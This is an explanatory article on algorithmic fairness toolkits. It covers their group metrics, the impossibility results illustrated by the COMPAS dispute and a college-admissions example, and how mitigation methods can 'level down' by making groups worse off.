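# Why algorithmic fairness toolkits can cause harms of their own

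## What is a fairness toolkit, and what do its metrics measure?

A fairness toolkit is a software library that measures how a model's decisions differ between groups of people and offers ways to reduce those differences. The model is usually a classifier, a program trained on past records to predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a patient will need extra care. Organisations use these predictions to decide who gets a loan or a job interview, and researchers have documented models that work far worse for some groups than for others. From 2018 on, companies and universities released free toolkits based on research into measuring and correcting these gaps.

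Fairness toolkits help find and reduce real gaps between groups. They can also leave people worse off, often because of what their metrics measure and omit.

The Center for Data Science and Public Policy at the University of Chicago released Aequitas in May 2018. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes an auditing tool for policymakers as well as programmers, with a web page where users upload a model's results and get a report. The tool only measured gaps between groups until *Aequitas Flow* (Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues, 2024) added methods for reducing them. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) presented IBM's toolkit in October 2018, which offered both from the start, with 71 metrics and nine correction methods. Fairlearn began as a Microsoft project in May 2018 and has had independent governance since 2021, according to *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík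 and colleagues, 2023). Google followed in December 2019 with a suite that *Fairness Indicators* (Xu and Doshi, 2019) introduced as a way to compute metrics with confidence intervals and at several decision thresholds. Many smaller projects exist, but *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) found that only 20 of 62 open-source fairness repositories still had active maintainers.

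### Load, measure, correct, measure again

Bellamy and colleagues demonstrate the routine on the Adult dataset, a collection of US census records that researchers have long used to practise predicting income. The user first loads the records. Each record has a label, which is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict and is tested against. Here the label is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The user then names the favourable outcome, in this case the high income, and the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age that divides people into groups for the test. AI Fairness 360 also requires the user to specify which group is privileged.

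With sex as the protected attribute and men as the privileged group, the toolkit prints a first metric of −0.1974, which means that the share of women with a high income is almost 20 percentage points below the share of men. The user then picks a mitigation method, a procedure that changes the training data, the training process or the outputs to reduce a gap between groups. Bellamy and colleagues choose one that weights the records. On records that they had held back for testing, the gap shrinks from −0.2021 to −0.0119.

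That last figure describes the weighted records, before any model has made a decision. The method sets the weights so that the two groups' shares come out equal, so a value near zero confirms little more than the arithmetic. It doesn't show whether a model trained on the weighted records treats men and women more alike, which is what matters. Bellamy and colleagues tested that separately, with 25 random splits of each of three datasets. For race in the Adult data, weighting reduced the gaps without much loss of accuracy. A method that switches uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group also reduced them, but accuracy fell significantly. Two methods designed to equalise error rates hardly changed anything.

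*Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models with the Fairlearn toolkit* (Dudík, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model trained on loan applications without data on applicants' sex. The model still produced a gap of 8 percentage points between men and women in adverse outcomes, because other columns in a dataset often carry the same information. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, call this the redlining effect. Fairlearn's methods reduced the gap to 1 point, with no statistically significant effect on the lender.

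### Four counts for each group

The metrics need only three columns of data: what the model predicted, what happened, and which group each person belongs to. Suppose a college allocates training places using a model that predicts who would finish the course. The college tests the model on records from a year when it admitted everyone, so it knows who finished. Groups A and B each had 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 finished in group A and 200 in group B.

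Sorting the applicants by prediction and by outcome gives four counts for each group, which together make up the confusion matrix:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): selected, would finish | 350 | 140 |
| False positives (FP): selected, would not finish | 150 | 60 |
| False negatives (FN): rejected, would finish | 150 | 60 |
| True negatives (TN): rejected, would not finish | 350 | 740 |

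Every rate in the toolkits' basic repertoire is one of these counts, or a sum of them, divided by another sum:

| Rate | What it is | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of the group for whom the outcome is true | (TP + FN) / everyone | 50% | 20% |
| Selection rate | share to whom the model gives the positive decision | (TP + FP) / everyone | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | among those who would finish, the share selected | TP / (TP + FN) | 70% | 70% |
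| False positive rate | among those who would not finish, the share selected | FP / (FP + TN) | 30% | 7.5% |
| Precision | among those selected, the share who would finish | TP / (TP + FP) | 70% | 70% |

A fairness criterion requires one or more of these rates to be equal across groups. Statistical parity, often called demographic parity, requires equal selection rates. The college's model doesn't meet it, since its rates differ by 30 percentage points. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, here 20% / 50% = 0.4. Many users compare this ratio with a threshold of 0.8, the "four-fifths rule". *Common fairness metrics*, a page in Fairlearn's guide, traces the rule to US federal employment law, where a ratio below 0.8 counts as initial evidence of discrimination, and calls its use as a general test of fairness wrong in many scenarios.

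Statistical parity does not measure what happens to people after the decision. If the college admitted exactly those applicants who would finish, it would select 50% of group A and 20% of group B, and the impact ratio would still be 0.4. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object to the criterion for this reason in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They add that a decision-maker can satisfy it by selecting the same percentage of each group, even if they choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other.

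Their own proposal compares people with the same outcome. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

Pr(selected | group A, outcome y) = Pr(selected | group B, outcome y), for y = true and for y = false.

Equal opportunity is the half of equalized odds that concerns people for whom the outcome is true. The college's model satisfies equal opportunity because 70% of the applicants who would finish get a place in each group. It fails equalized odds because 30% of group A's applicants who would not finish get a place, compared with only 7.5% of group B's. This difference favors group A because a training place is a benefit. If people were being selected for a fraud investigation instead, the same figures would put group A at a disadvantage, since its innocent members would be four times as likely to be investigated as group B's.

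Predictive parity requires that, among the people the model selected, the outcome is true for the same share in each group. The model passes, because that share is 70% in both groups. Calibration extends the idea from decisions to scores. A score of 30% should mean that the outcome is true for 30% of the people who get it, in every group. The college's table has no scores, but one can treat the decision as a score with two values. "Selected" then means a 70% chance of finishing in both groups. "Rejected" means a 30% chance in group A (150 of 500) and a 7.5% chance in group B (60 of 800), so this crude score isn't calibrated. A score with more values could be calibrated and still lead to exactly these decisions.

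The same model, in a single test, therefore passes equal opportunity and predictive parity but fails statistical parity and equalized odds. When base rates differ this much, arithmetic prevents any useful model from meeting all the criteria, so better engineering can't resolve the conflict.

Toolkits add to the confusion by calculating and naming metrics differently. To express equalized odds as one number, Fairlearn reports the larger of the two gaps, here 0.225. AI Fairness 360 has an "average odds difference", the mean of the two, which is −0.1125 for the same model. Because the average keeps each gap's sign, a gap in true positive rates can cancel an opposite gap in false positive rates and give a result of zero. The same name can also refer to different metrics. Saleiro and colleagues define statistical parity as each group making up an equal share of the people selected, which matches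 the usual definition, equal selection rates, only when the groups are the same size. If a model selected 20% of 900 applicants in one group and 20% of 100 in another, it would pass under the usual definition but fail under theirs, because it would select 180 people from the first group and 20 from the second.

### Before, during and after training

Mitigation methods fall into three groups, based on the stage at which they are applied. Bellamy and colleagues say the choice among them depends on what the user can access. A user who controls the training data can change it, but one who sees only the finished model's outputs can change only those outputs.

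Reweighting, which AI Fairness 360 spells "reweighing", is applied before training. Kamiran and Calders wanted to remove the link between group and outcome from the training records without altering any labels, so they gave some records more influence than others. According to the software documentation of Holistic AI, a fairness company, each record's weight is the expected frequency of its combination of group and label divided by the observed frequency. In the college's data, 700 of 2,000 applicants finished, or 35%. If finishing had nothing to do with group, each group would have 350 finishers. Group A has 500, so each gets a weight of 350/500 = 0.7. Group B has 200, so each gets 350/200 = 1.75. By the same reasoning, non-finishers get 1.3 in group A and about 0.81 in group B. For a training algorithm that uses these weights, both groups have a base rate of 35%.

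Fairness methods applied during training usually impose a constraint. The user sets a bound on some gap between groups, such as the difference in selection rates, and the software searches for the most accurate model within it. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, showed how to do this with ordinary training code. Their algorithm trains a model, checks how far it breaks the constraint, adjusts the penalties for selecting or rejecting members of each group, and trains again, over many rounds. The result is a randomized classifier, which picks one of several models by chance for each decision, so two applicants with identical files can get different answers. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on mitigation methods, notes that with one version in AI Fairness 360, the gap between two groups can reach twice the figure the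 user enters.

The simplest correction after training is to use a different cut-off score for each group. Hardt and colleagues worked out how to choose the cut-offs so that a given model meets equal opportunity or equalized odds with the least loss. For equalized odds, the cut-offs may have to be partly random. This method leaves the model unchanged, but the deployer, the organisation that uses the model to make decisions about people, must know each applicant's group when making the decision.

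Fairlearn's version can aim at other criteria, including statistical parity. The college currently fills 700 places, 500 from group A and 200 from group B. To equalise the selection rates, it could raise the cut-off for group A and lower it for group B until each group has 350 places. This would improve the metric to a perfect 1.0, but only 200 people in group B would finish the course, so at least 150 of the group's 350 places would go to people who would not finish.

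### What the software takes for granted

A user cannot judge the quality of three columns of data from the columns alone, so a toolkit's results depend on several assumptions that the user has to check by other means.

The plainest assumption behind most of these metrics is that the label is right. All the criteria except statistical parity compare the model with the recorded outcome, so they inherit whatever is wrong with it. Kamiran and Calders imagine an employment bureau that trains a model on past hiring, where a "successful match" means that the company hired the applicant. If companies systematically favoured white men for senior posts, the label records that preference as if it were merit, and a model that reproduced the label perfectly would satisfy equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues proved more generally that two situations can produce exactly the same statistics even when group,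 features and outcome depend on one another in different ways, and people may judge those situations quite differently. For example, group B's lower finishing rate might come from weaker schooling or from hostile teachers on the course. The four counts would be identical in both cases, so the college could not use any metric built on them to identify the cause.

The user also has to choose the right groups and the right level at which to compare them. TensorFlow's *Fairness Indicators*, a guide to Google's toolkit, warns that figures for each race may look equitable while particular combinations of race and gender do badly. Splitting people more finely can also reverse a finding. Fairlearn's guide gives the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, when men had the higher acceptance rate overall. Broken down by department, the data showed a bias against women in four of 85 departments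 and against men in six. Women had applied more often to the departments that were hardest to get into. But smaller groups produce noisier rates, and testing more groups means that more will fail by chance.

The test data must also resemble the people the model will be used on. The college tested on a year in which it admitted everyone. If different people apply the next year, the rates in the table will no longer describe the applicants. TensorFlow's guidance warns that unrepresentative data can yield "deceptively good fairness metrics" and advises developers to keep testing after launch. The amount of data matters too. In IBM's experiments, the fairness figures were markedly less certain for a German credit dataset of 1,000 people than for the Adult dataset, which has 45,222 records.

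The most important assumption for what follows is that a smaller gap between groups is better. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report the criticism that mitigation is "strictly egalitarian" because it considers how groups fare relative to each other and neglects how well each group fares. If the college rejected all 2,000 applicants, selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates would be zero in both groups, and the model would meet statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds exactly. Hardt and colleagues mention this trivial solution, and their method also minimises a loss to avoid it, but a user who looks only at the gap has no such protection.

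Toolkit developers say much of this openly. Weerts and colleagues write that nobody can fully "de-bias" a system, and that the right decision is sometimes not to deploy it. Xu and Doshi call measurement a first step. These warnings may not reach the person reading the metric.

### When the tool is the cause

A tool can cause harm in two senses. The first is that someone is worse off than they would have been without the intervention. This compares the decision a person gets after the correction with the one they would have got from the uncorrected model, or from whatever the deployer would have used instead. An applicant from group A who loses a place because the college raised the cut-off is worse off in this sense, and so is an applicant from group B who gets in under the lowered cut-off, drops out and still owes the fees. These cases call for different verdicts because the lost place goes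 to someone else, which many people would defend as just, while the debt falls on a member of the group the college was trying to help.

The other is that an unfair system stays in use because it passed. No individual decision changes, so comparing outcomes before and after the audit would show no difference. Suppose hostile teaching drives group B's students out. An audit that looked only at equal opportunity would clear the college's model, and a college that had been about to investigate its low finishing rate might then decide not to. If the college would have carried on in the same way without any audit, the unfairness is just as real, but the toolkit didn't cause it.

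## Why can a model not satisfy every fairness metric at once?

The conflict between fairness metrics drew wide attention in 2016, in a dispute over the COMPAS score. The US company Northpointe sold the score to the criminal justice system as a prediction of whether a defendant would reoffend. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Scores run from 1 to 10 and a high score counts against the defendant, so a positive prediction here is a burden rather than a benefit like a training place.

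A news organisation obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 and compared them with arrests over the next two years. In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, any score above 4 counts as a prediction of reoffending, which gives these figures:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Rated higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
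| Rated low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Rated low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. Of those who did not reoffend, 45% had a higher-risk rating, almost twice the share among white defendants who did not reoffend. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) recounts Northpointe's reply that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, meaning that a higher-risk rating was correct about equally often for both groups. Both results are correct and can be calculated from the eight counts above.

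Critics also said that ProPublica had set the cut-off too low, but Chouldechova found a large imbalance in error rates at a cut-off of 7 as well. A flaw in the data affects the precision figures cited by one side more than the error rates cited by the other. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traces the flaw to how ProPublica assembled the records, which left too many reoffenders in them. Correcting it lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and also lowers precision. The error rates hardly change, because the false positive rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend and the true positive rate only from people who did, so the share of reoffenders in the data makes little difference.

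### One equation links the metrics

Chouldechova showed that no change to COMPAS could have satisfied both sides. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Its true and false positives number:

TP = TPR × p × N

FP = FPR × (1 − p) × N

For every true positive there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives, where PPV (positive predictive value) is another name for precision. Dividing the second line by the first gives the same quantity in another form, (1 − p)/p × FPR/TPR. Setting the two equal and solving for the false positive rate gives:

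FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

A group's false positive rate equals the odds of the outcome in that group, multiplied by a factor that depends only on precision and by the true positive rate. If two groups have equal precision and equal true positive rates but different base rates, their odds differ, so their false positive rates must differ in the same proportion.

In Broward County, the odds of reoffending were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If Northpointe had made precision and true positive rates equal for both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would still have been 1.63 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91, mainly because COMPAS also correctly flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. The difference in base rates therefore made some imbalance in the errors unavoidable, but it did not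 fully determine the size of that imbalance.

The college from the earlier example has the same problem in a purer form. Its model has 70% precision and a 70% true positive rate in both groups. The odds of finishing are 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so the false positive rates, 30% and 7.5%, differ by a factor of exactly four. Suppose the college wants to close that gap or the gap in selection rates. Each repair moves something else:

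| Repair | Group A: TPR, FPR, precision | Group B: TPR, FPR, precision | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70%, 30%, 70% | 70%, 7.5%, 70% | (equalized odds and statistical parity fail already) |
| Select less carefully in group B until its false positive rate is 30% | 70%, 30%, 70% | 70%, 30%, 37% | Predictive parity |
| Cut group A from 500 places to 125, at the same precision | 17.5%, 7.5%, 70% | 70%, 7.5%, 70% | Equal opportunity |
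| Cut group A from 500 places to 200, at the same precision | 28%, 12%, 70% | 70%, 7.5%, 70% | Equal opportunity |

The first repair gives places to 180 more people in group B who would not finish. The second turns away more than four-fifths of the people in group A who would finish. The third achieves statistical parity by giving places to 20% of each group, and it keeps predictive parity. But an applicant who would finish then has a 28% chance of a place in one group and a 70% chance in the other. The college also cannot raise group B's false positive rate to 30% while keeping that group's precision at 70%, because the equation would then require a true positive rate of 280%.

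When groups have different base rates, a model can have the same precision, false positive rate and true positive rate in every group only if it makes no false positives. Precision is then 100% and the false positive rate is zero in every group, and the true positive rates can be equal at any level. Models that predict human behaviour do make false positives.

### Scores have the same problem

Many models produce a probability and leave the decision to someone else. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, asked whether such scores can meet three conditions together. The scores must be calibrated in each group. The average score must also be the same in both groups among people who have the outcome, and the same in both groups among people who do not. These last two conditions extend equalized odds from decisions to scores.

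Their proof is short enough to run on the college. If the scores are calibrated, then the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who would finish. (Ten people with a score of 30% contribute 3 to the total, and three of them finish.) Let y be the average score of applicants who would finish and x the average score of those who would not. The second and third conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so:

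Group A: 500x + 500y = 500

Group B: 800x + 200y = 200

The first equation gives x + y = 1 and the second gives 4x + y = 1. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1. Everyone who would finish then has a score of 100% and everyone else has a score of 0%, which is perfect prediction.

If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical, and many values of x and y would solve them. The college could even give every applicant the base rate as a score, which would meet all three conditions but be useless for choosing between applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that perfect prediction and equal base rates are the only two exceptions. The proof holds regardless of where the scores come from, so it also applies to a judge who estimates each defendant's risk by hand.

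Statistical parity also conflicts with these conditions. For scores, it requires the same average in both groups, but calibrated scores average 50% in group A and 20% in group B, because the average equals the base rate. For decisions, it conflicts with equalized odds. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. If both groups have the same error rates, the selection rate is 0.5 TPR + 0.5 FPR in group A and 0.2 TPR + 0.8 FPR in group B. These match only if TPR and FPR are equal, which would mean that applicants who would finish are no more likely to be selected than those who would not.

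### Calibration leaves room for one error rate

A toolkit user could instead keep the scores calibrated and equalise only one kind of error. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) measured errors in scores by averages, as Kleinberg and colleagues did. They proved that, unless prediction is perfect, calibration is compatible with at most one equal-error constraint. The reason is in the two equations above. If y is the same in both groups, x must be four times as high in group A as in group B.

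IBM's AI Fairness 360 includes a method called "calibrated equalized odds", which meets a single error constraint by worsening predictions for the group that had the better ones. It replaces the scores of randomly chosen members of that group with the group's base rate. This keeps the scores calibrated and raises the group's errors until they match the other group's.

Suppose the college turns its decisions into scores: 70% for everyone selected, 30% for group A's rejected applicants and 7.5% for group B's. These scores are calibrated. Applicants who would finish have an average score of 58% in group A and 51% in group B. To lower group A's average to 51%, the college has to give 84% of the group's applicants, chosen at random, a score of 50% regardless of what is in their files. This widens the gap between the groups' applicants who would not finish, because their average rises from 42%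 to 49% in group A and stays at 12% in group B.

Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other method makes fewer errors, provided that nobody can improve the predictions for the group with the higher errors. They tried it on three datasets:

- On the Adult income data, they equalised the false negatives of women and men. This was feasible, but it widened the gap in false positives and raised the overall error.
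- On data about heart disease, they compared middle-aged adults with seniors and counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm. The weighted errors were nearly equal to begin with, so the correction cost little. The two groups could still expect different kinds of error.
- On COMPAS, it was impossible to equalise false positives. Even giving every white defendant the same score would not have made the scores bad enough to match those of Black defendants.

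They advise practitioners to choose between calibration and equal error rates, and suggest that better data on the group with the higher errors would help more than either, which depends on such data being available. The proviso in their proof matters for the same reason, since a deployer can mistake a limit of its current model for a mathematical one.

### How much is left after the theorems

All these results concern exact equality, and it can still be possible to narrow one gap without widening another. If the college found a better model, with 90% precision and the same 70% true positive rate in both groups, the false positive rates would fall to 7.8% and 1.9%. The gap between them would shrink from 22.5 percentage points to 5.8, and no other gap would open. But the ratio between them would remain four to one, so a report that gave only ratios would not show the improvement.

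Whether a model can come close to equality on every metric depends on how far apart the groups' base rates are. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that approximately meeting their three conditions requires approximately perfect prediction or approximately equal base rates, but "approximately" can cover a wide range. Suppose the college keeps its scores calibrated and accepts differences of up to 5 points between the groups in each of the two average scores. With base rates of 50% and 20%, applicants who would finish must average at least 87% and those who would not at most 8%, which few models achieve. With base rates of 50% and 40%, it is enough for applicants who would finish to average 70% to 75% and those who would not to average 20% to 25%.

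In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) used this kind of tolerance to make a more optimistic case. They first derived a formula for equalising false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct. If base rates differ by d and the user accepts differences of up to γ in each metric, the share of all conceivable pairs of error rates that can qualify is 4γ/d − 4γ²/d². For the college, with d = 0.3 and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the share is 56%. This somewhat overstates the prospects, because it includes models no better than guessing and because accuracy is easier to equalise than precision.

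Bell and colleagues then turned to precision and to real records, covering exam results in Ukraine, pupils in Portugal, borrowers in Taiwan, diabetes patients in Bangladesh and residents of New York. For each combination of outcome and protected attribute, they asked whether a model could select people with nearly equal precision, false positive rates and false negative rates across groups. In 29 of 32 combinations it could, for at least some number of places. The gap in base rates wasn't the only factor. For long journeys to work in New York, base rates differed by almost 21 points between racial groups, yet selections of anywhere from 5% to 55% of people met all three conditions. For a Ukrainian exam in German, base rates differed by 18 points between rural and urban pupils, and no selection met them. The New York base rates were much closer to 50%, where the team found that solutions are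 most common.

This is good evidence that the practical difficulty is smaller than the exact theorems suggest, but it's weaker than the figure of 29 of 32 makes it look, because the search program used every person's outcome to choose whom to select. A model has to select people without that information, and Bell and colleagues leave open how to train one that finds such a selection.

Bell and colleagues also found that near-equality gets easier when there are fewer places to give out, which they attribute to higher precision among the top-ranked candidates. The college example shows another reason. With 150 places instead of 700, and precision still at 70%, the college could admit, in each group, 15% of the applicants who would finish. The false positive rates would be 6.4% and 1.6%, still a ratio of four to one but less than 5 points apart. By their standard, the model would come close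 to satisfying all the fairness metrics, even though 85% of the applicants who would have finished would not get a place.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) proposes a different approach, which gets exact equality by applying the criteria to different things. The scores must be calibrated, and the decisions made from them at a single cut-off must have equal error rates. The college could do this with the first repair in the table above. Group A's selected applicants would get a score of 70% and its rejected applicants 30%. In group B the scores would be 37% and 10%. All four scores are accurate, and a cut-off of 35% for everyone produces a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups.

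Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to COMPAS and removed the difference in error rates between Black and white defendants while keeping the scores calibrated. This is consistent with the failure that Pleiss and colleagues reported on the same scores, because they had tried to equalise average scores rather than decisions at a cut-off. Chouldechova's equation also still holds. Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that precision has to differ between groups and that their method changes some scores at random. In the college's case, someone selected from group A would have a 70% chance of finishing, compared with 37% for someone selected from group B. Northpointe could have used the method to answer ProPublica's objection, but it would have had to give up the metric it had used to defend itself.

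They also used a US household survey to simulate a lender. Without correction, 79.5% of the more educated applicants who would pay their bills got a loan, compared with 66.1% of the less educated ones. The method brought both shares to 72.7% and raised the lender's loss by about 3%. Leaving sensitive columns out of the data, a common alternative, lowered the shares to 60.3% and 51.8% and raised the loss by 14%.

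### Does fairness require all of these criteria?

If some of the criteria are not requirements of fairness, a model can fail them without being unfair, and the theorems describe a less serious conflict. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), by the philosopher Brian Hedden, argues that some are not requirements, using a thought experiment about coins. People in two rooms each hold a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor reads the mark, reports it as the score, and predicts heads if the chance is above half. No further information about the coins would improve its predictions, and it ignores the rooms, so it's hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone.

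Now suppose that half the coins in the first room have a 90% chance of heads and half have a 10% chance, while in the second room the chances are 60% and 40%. Half the coins in each room land heads, but the true positive rate is 90% in the first room and 60% in the second, and the false positive rates are 10% and 40%. Precision also differs between the rooms. Hedden concludes that none of the usual criteria is necessary for fairness, except possibly calibration within each group.

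Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, reach a related conclusion through statistics. The distribution of risk within a group and the position of the cut-off together determine nearly every metric in use. A difference in error rates may therefore come from the distribution of risk, as it does with the coins, and this is hard to distinguish from discrimination. They call this the problem of infra-marginality. Prejudice shows at the margin, where a decision-maker holds one group to a stricter cut-off than another, but error rates also include people far from the cut-off, whom a change in it would not affect.

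This is a strong argument against reading an error-rate gap as proof of prejudice. It's a weaker defence of any particular model because, as Corbett-Davies and Goel note, the spread of risk depends on which features and outcome the developer chose. If the college has detailed school records for group A and little more than a postcode for group B, group B's scores will bunch around its average. More of its capable applicants may then fall below the cut-off, even though every score is calibrated. Those applicants have a fair complaint about the data, and the gap in error rates may be the first sign of the problem.

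A judge needs a score to mean the same thing for everyone who gets it, but defendants also have reason to care about error rates. In a response to Northpointe, ProPublica argued that things look different to defendants, especially those whom COMPAS wrongly classed as future criminals. Chouldechova showed that if a high-risk rating adds a fixed penalty, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants who would not reoffend is that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and a penalty of one extra year in custody, the difference is about two and a half months. Calibration does not reduce it. Hedden could reply that the fault lies with the sentencing rule rather than the prediction. That may be right, but an auditor of a deployed system has to answer for both.

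### The software leaves the choice to its user

A fairness toolkit can calculate all of these metrics, but it cannot determine which of them should count. From the same results, the college's managers could truthfully report that their model passes two of the criteria, and group B's applicants that it fails two others. Northpointe and ProPublica did much the same, but they argued in public, and each had a reason to check the other's figures. Inside an organisation, one developer might choose the metric without anyone else hearing about the others.

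The choice of metric matters more once the user applies a mitigation method, because most methods target a single criterion. A developer who uses one to equalize selection rates won't see how precision changed unless they measure that too. Amsterdam's officials faced this conflict between metrics with a model that selected welfare applications for investigation.

Bell and colleagues mention the Fairness Tree, a decision aid for matching a metric to a situation, and say that the tolerance for differences should be fixed in advance, in consultation with people who have a stake in the result. Asking who is harmed by each kind of error also helps. In a tutoring scheme, false negatives matter most because the scheme overlooks pupils who need it, while in pre-trial detention, false positives matter most because they affect defendants who would not have reoffended. But these are judgements about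 whose losses count for more, and a user can also run every metric first and then decide which one to call fairness.

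## When does closing a gap between groups make people worse off?

Suppose a screening test detects 90% of cancers in one group of patients and 80% in another. A hospital could close the gap by improving the test's detection rate for the second group to 90%, or by degrading it for the first group to 80%. Either way, the true positive rates are equal, so the test gets a perfect score for equal opportunity. But the degraded test misses 200 of every 1,000 cancers in the first group instead of 100, and it detects no more in the second.

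Levelling down closes a gap by making one or more groups worse off while no group gains. A gap metric can't detect this because it records only the difference between two rates, not the rates themselves. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call most group criteria underspecified for this reason. Equal opportunity, for example, requires two rates to match but doesn't set a level for them.

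A gap metric can even rate a model as fairer when it is worse for every group. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) compares two models. The first has true positive rates of 50% for the worst-off group and 60% for the best-off, while the second has rates of 65% and 95%. The second model is better for both groups, but it does worse on a common measure, differential fairness. This is the logarithm of the ratio between the best group's rate and the worst group's, and a lower score counts as fairer. The first model scores 0.18 and the second 0.38.

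Some researchers use "levelling down" more broadly than the sense given above. Mittelstadt and colleagues also apply it to some cases in which the worse-off group gains, and Maheshwari and colleagues apply it whenever the best-off or the worst-off group loses. They therefore count more cases than they would under the stricter definition.

### The cheapest way to close a gap

Most mitigation methods search for the most accurate model whose gap is small enough. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain how this search leads to losses. Every classifier makes some predictions with low confidence, and changing those decisions reduces accuracy only slightly. If a patient has a 55% chance of cancer, referring her is right 55% of the time and not referring her 45%, so withdrawing the referral lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.1. Referring a patient with a 20% chance lowers it by 0.6.

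If the worse-served group has few borderline patients left to refer, the way to equalize rates with the least loss of accuracy is to withdraw referrals from borderline patients in the other group. Five or six of every ten patients who lose a referral this way have cancer, yet there is only one fewer correct decision overall, because the false alarms avoided almost balance the cancers missed.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two toolkits. They took Fairlearn's introductory example on the Adult income data, allowed a more complex model, and enforced equal selection rates, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates in turn. They also ran AI Fairness 360's reweighting on German credit data. In each run, the gap closed because one group rose and the other fell.

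That isn't strictly levelling down, since one group gained. They object that the other group's loss may have been unnecessary. A college with a fixed number of places can admit one more applicant only by rejecting another, but a hospital can detect one patient's cancer without missing someone else's, unless it is short of scanners or staff.

### Image classifiers often got worse for both groups

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested seven existing methods on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, with sex as the protected attribute. The networks had to recognise 13 features, such as glasses, grey hair or a smile, and each method had a baseline, a similar network without the correction. Four of the methods gave these averages:

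| Method | Higher true positive rate | Lower true positive rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the gap during training | 73.9% → 56.1% | 61.3% → 52.3% | 12.5 → 3.8 |
| Blending images from both groups | 80.9% → 47.9% | 72.9% → 44.3% | 8.0 → 3.6 |
| Weighting | 72.3% → 67.4% | 57.1% → 59.7% | 15.2 → 7.7 |
| Domain-independent models | 72.3% → 75.6% | 57.1% → 66.1% | 15.2 → 9.6 |

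The penalty and the blended images levelled down, and with blending the networks missed more than half of the true cases in both groups. Weighting raised the share of true cases detected in one group and lowered it in the other. The domain-independent models raised that share in both groups, but their accuracy fell in both, so they must also have produced more false alarms.

Zietlow and colleagues conclude that existing methods improve fairness by degrading classifiers for all groups. This is nearly true of accuracy, which all seven methods lowered by 0.1 to 5.1 points in the group with lower accuracy. The conclusion is too broad for true positive rates, as the last two rows show.

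They trace the problem to the networks' capacity, meaning how complex a pattern they can learn. A simple model trained on census records makes mistakes even on the records it learned from. If it makes more of them in one group, the software can measure the difference during training and shift some of the mistakes to the other group. A large image network can fit its training photographs almost perfectly, so its error rate on them is near zero in both groups. The gap appears only on new photographs, so a fairness constraint has nothing to correct during training.

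In their analysis, a group's expected error has three parts: noise in the labels, bias (error that remains because the model can't fit the data) and variance (error from generalising beyond a limited sample). For large image networks the first two nearly vanish, which leaves:

gap between groups A and B ≈ |variance in A − variance in B|

A constraint on the training photographs can't measure this difference. Zietlow and colleagues suggest why the methods narrow the gap anyway. Random guessing has no gap, so almost anything that damages a network can bring the groups closer together. For instance, a penalty may add noise to the training, and poor synthetic images may distort it. The argument applies only to fairness criteria that a perfect model would always satisfy, which include equalized odds but not statistical parity.

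Attempts to close gaps between groups have also made medical models perform worse. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) compared nine methods on two collections of X-rays. The methods that achieved equality between groups did so by worsening performance for every group. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020) tested penalties of varying strength on differences between groups' predictions. It used patient records from several healthcare databases to train models for 25 combinations of database, medical outcome and protected attribute. The penalties almost always worsened several measures of performance within groups.

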